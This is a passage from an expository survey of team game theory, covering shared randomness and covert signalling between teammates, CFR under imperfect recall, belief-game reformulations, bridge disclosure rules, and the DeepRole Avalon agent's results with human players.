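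Basilico and colleagues proved that, in games where everyone moves once and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a shared random plan can multiply the team's score by at most m^(n − 2), where n is the number of players including the opponent and m is the number of actions each has. Some games reach this limit. For example, three teammates who must all match an opponent's secret choice from ten options succeed once in 1,000 attempts if they randomise separately and once in ten if they share a random plan. The typical benefit may be smaller, since Celli and Gatti found that teams in random games lost very little by being unable to communicate.

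Strangers cannot use a shared coin unless they have agreed on one. In the coin game, two strangers who each toss their own coin are back to 1/4.

### Signalling in front of an opponent

Teammates can also use a shared coin to hide a message from an opponent. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one player sees a random bit and sends a public one-bit signal. A partner and an opponent both see the signal and guess the bit. The team wins only if the partner is right and the opponent is wrong.

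If the signal always equals the bit, the opponent can read it too, and the team never wins. If the signal reveals nothing, the partner guesses at random and the team wins a quarter of the time. The calculation for the coin game shows that no partly revealing code does better than a quarter when the players randomise separately.

Suppose the teammates toss a coin before the game, and the signal equals the bit after heads and its opposite after tails. The partner knows which code is in use and is always right, but the opponent has to guess the code, so it is wrong half the time and the team wins half its games.

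Both codes are deterministic and easy for the partner to read. Only the choice between them is random. A team that can agree on a secret in advance can therefore be readable to a partner without becoming readable to an opponent. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) lists as an advantage of advance coordination that each teammate can follow a simple, understandable strategy.

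### A team as one forgetful player

Carminati and colleagues treat the team as a single player, called a coordinator, that makes every member's decisions. The coordinator has imperfect memory. In the signalling game, it knows the bit when it acts for the sender but has forgotten it when it acts for the partner, because the partner never saw the bit.

This causes two problems for CFR. First, it stores a separate set of probabilities for each information set and draws each action independently. This loses nothing for a player with perfect recall. Kuhn proved in 1953 that such a player can achieve the same results by randomising at each decision as by drawing a complete plan before the game. A forgetful player cannot always do so. In the signalling game, the sender and the partner cannot reproduce the shared coin by randomising independently, so the best policy CFR could store wins only a quarter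 of the time.

The second problem is that CFR's proof requires perfect recall. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) explains that when players forget, the regret at each information set still shrinks as 1/√T, but the sum of these regrets may no longer bound the regret for the whole game.

CFR's guarantee still holds when players forget some kinds of information. In one poker game, each player privately rolls a die in each of two betting rounds, and the higher total wins. A player who remembers only the total after the second roll has lost nothing useful. Lanctot and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds for this and other "well-formed" games, in which the situations a player confuses are essentially copies of one another. But teammates with different private information usually face situations that differ in ways that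 matter.

### Restoring the guarantee

In the coin game, CFR works if one learner chooses for both teammates. The learner then has four joint actions: both heads, both tails, and the two mismatches. Suppose it starts by choosing each with equal probability, against an opponent who guesses heads or tails with equal probability. The two matching actions each score 1/2, the mismatches score 0, and the current policy scores 1/4. Only the matching actions have positive regret, so from the next round the learner chooses each of them half the time. The opponent has no reason to change, and the team keeps scoring 1/2.

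For games with several decisions, Carminati and colleagues convert the game into a "belief game". The coordinator now works like the one Sokota and colleagues used in cooperative games, giving the acting player a complete rule based only on what all the teammates know. The belief game has two coordinators with opposing goals, and they can randomise.

In the signalling game, the coordinator first chooses one of four rules for the sender: send the bit, send its opposite, always send 0 or always send 1. It then sees the signal and tells the partner what to guess. Because the coordinator remembers the rule it chose, it has perfect recall and CFR's guarantee applies again. One optimal strategy is to choose between the first two rules with equal probability. Before the real game, the teammates draw one complete plan and each memorise it.

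As in cooperative games, the number of rules grows quickly. Suppose two players at a Texas hold'em table secretly cooperate. Each could hold any of 1,326 hands, so even with only two actions available, the coordinator has 2¹³²⁶ (about 10³⁹⁹) possible rules for a single decision.

A belief game can have up to b^(d(2k + 1)) histories, where b is the largest number of actions at any decision, d is the length of the game and k measures how much private information teammates do not share. Carminati and colleagues avoid some of this growth by merging situations in which a coordinator has the same belief but arrived by different routes. The size of the merged version is at most proportional to

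|H| · (b + 1)^(k + 1)

where |H| is the number of histories in the original game. The length of the game is no longer in the exponent, but k still is. In their tests, the method was much faster than earlier ones when k was small.

#### How hard these games are

Carminati and colleagues also determined how hard it is to solve games between two teams. Finding the best strategy with a shared random plan is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could instantly get answers to NP problems. Without shared randomness, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is generally thought to be harder. Unless these classes turn out to be much easier than researchers expect, no reformulation will allow CFR to solve every team game efficiently.

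Finding any approximate Nash equilibrium is easier than finding a team-maxmin equilibrium. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that efficient algorithms exist for the easier problem, but the equilibrium they find may be much worse for the team than the team-maxmin equilibrium.

Other algorithms avoid listing every joint plan. They solve the game using only a short list of plans, add the joint plan that does best against the opponent's current strategy, and repeat. Celli and Gatti used this approach and proved that some optimal strategy mixes relatively few plans.

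*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) combines a similar loop with reinforcement learning for teams that do not know how likely each hidden feature of the game is. One part of the algorithm looks for the probabilities that would give the team the most regret, and another trains the team against them. Once those probabilities and the opponent's strategy are fixed, minimising regret is the same as maximising payoff, so designers can train the team with ordinary cooperative methods. The algorithm measures regret for the whole team, whereas CFR calculates it separately at each decision.

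All this assumes that teammates want exactly the same thing. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) studies teams whose members have different payoffs, and points out that identical payoffs allow researchers to treat a team as one player.

### What bridge partners must disclose

Bridge partners can agree on their methods in advance, but the rules limit how much they can keep secret. Law 40 of the Laws of Duplicate Bridge requires each partnership to make its understandings available to its opponents, including habits the partners have learned by playing together but never discussed (*Partnership Understandings*, copy from the Polish bridge federation, PZBS). A player who answers an opponent's question about a partner's bid must explain what the partnership's agreements and experience reveal, but need not explain inferences that any bridge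 player could make. The World Bridge Federation approved this edition of the laws in 2017 (WBF, *2017 Laws Approved*, 2017).

Law 40 also requires the information partners convey through their agreements to come from the calls, plays and conditions of the current deal, which rules out a coin tossed in secret before the game. The federation's systems policy bans encrypted signals by defenders, the pair trying to stop the other side from making its contract. Bridge Club Live's *Permitted Leads, Signals and Discards* quotes the policy, which covers messages hidden from the opponent "because of some key available only to the defenders", and the shared coin in the signalling game is such a key.

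Players can still bluff by departing from the agreed meaning of a bid, provided their partner has no more reason than the opponents to expect it. If a player does this repeatedly, the habit becomes an understanding that the pair must disclose. Under the laws, partners therefore can't share a secret source of unpredictability, although each can be unpredictable alone.

Disclosing what a bridge bid means does not reveal the bidder's exact cards, just as publishing a poker strategy does not reveal a player's hand. The same bid can also be more useful to a partner than to an opponent. If a bid promises at least five spades, a partner with four knows that the pair has at least nine, whereas an opponent knows only about the bidder's five. Partners can therefore communicate usefully even though their opponents know what the bids mean.

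These rules would also apply to bidding systems that a program invented, such as those joint policy search produces. Before the program could enter an ordinary tournament, its designers would have to explain its system in terms that human opponents could use.

### DeepRole and hidden allies

In *The Resistance: Avalon*, some players do not know who their partners are. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a CFR-based program for the five-player game. DeepRole played well with human strangers although it had trained only by self-play.

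Three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. The spies know each other, and one Resistance member, Merlin, knows everyone's side. The other two Resistance members know only their own role. In each round, players propose a group to go on a mission and vote on it publicly. Resistance members on a mission must help it succeed, while spies can secretly make it fail. The spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, they can still win if one of them, the Assassin, correctly guesses who Merlin is. Merlin therefore has to guide allies without becoming too easy for the spies to identify.

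DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible assignments of roles. After each vote or mission, it raises the probability of assignments under which the players' actions were likely and rules out impossible ones, such as those with no spy on a mission that failed. It then uses CFR+ to plan ahead from these probabilities, with neural networks estimating the values of later positions, as in DeepStack. Serrino and colleagues trained 45 networks, one for each combination of mission results and number of rejected proposals, on situations they had solved with CFR.

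Tests of DeepRole on ProAvalon, a website for playing Avalon, produced 2,189 games that mixed people and programs. The people knew which players were programs. They could chat, but DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages. The table shows how often a fifth player won after joining four others, with standard errors.

| Fifth player | Other four | All games, % | As Resistance, % | As spy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
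| DeepRole | DeepRole | 46.9 ± 0.6 | 34.4 ± 0.7 | 65.6 ± 0.9 |
| Person | DeepRole | 38.8 ± 1.3 | 25.6 ± 1.5 | 57.8 ± 2.0 |
| DeepRole | People | 60.0 ± 5.5 | 51.4 ± 8.2 | 67.4 ± 7.1 |
| Person | People | 48.1 ± 1.2 | 40.3 ± 1.5 | 59.7 ± 1.9 |

The third row is the most relevant to cooperation with strangers, but it covers only 80 games. DeepRole was a spy in 43 of them (54%), compared with 40% for people in all-human games, and spies win more often. If DeepRole had been a spy 40% of the time, its win rate would have been about 58%, which is about ten points higher than people's. That lead is roughly 1.7 standard errors, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

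DeepRole is still evidence against the strong claim that CFR cannot produce a good partner for strangers. It was probably at least as useful to human teammates as another person, even though it trained without human games and there was no proof that its strategy would converge in a five-player game.

DeepRole's result in Avalon is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that CFR gives players no way to settle on the same arbitrary convention. Many actions in Avalon have a natural meaning. Voting for a mission suggests trust in its members, and a failed mission proves that a spy was present, whatever conventions the players use. A colour hint in Hanabi has no fixed meaning beyond the cards it points out. Serrino and colleagues also did not report pairing separately trained copies of DeepRole, or ask people whether they found it predictable. In Diplomacy, where players also have to cooperate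 with rivals, a program that searched with plain regret matching scored slightly below an even share in games with people.

CFR was also only part of DeepRole. Serrino and colleagues found that DeepRole was stronger than a simpler agent that used Monte Carlo CFR on a reduced version of Avalon. Removing the deduction step and a specialised layer of the neural networks made DeepRole weaker.

In *Hidden-Role Games* (2023), Carminati, Zhang and colleagues later found exact equilibria for versions of five- and six-player Avalon that allow communication. A random plan agreed within the team is not a suitable model for this game, because players cannot agree on a secret with teammates they have not yet identified. The researchers instead imagined a trusted mediator who collects everyone's private information and recommends actions, knowing that spies may lie. This turns the problem into a two-player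 zero-sum game between the mediator and the spies.

If players can send private messages and the spies are a minority, the players can replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol. Carminati and colleagues point out that optimal play is therefore likely to involve messages that look nothing like ordinary language. A person who did not know the protocol could not take part in it, even if every other Resistance member followed it perfectly.
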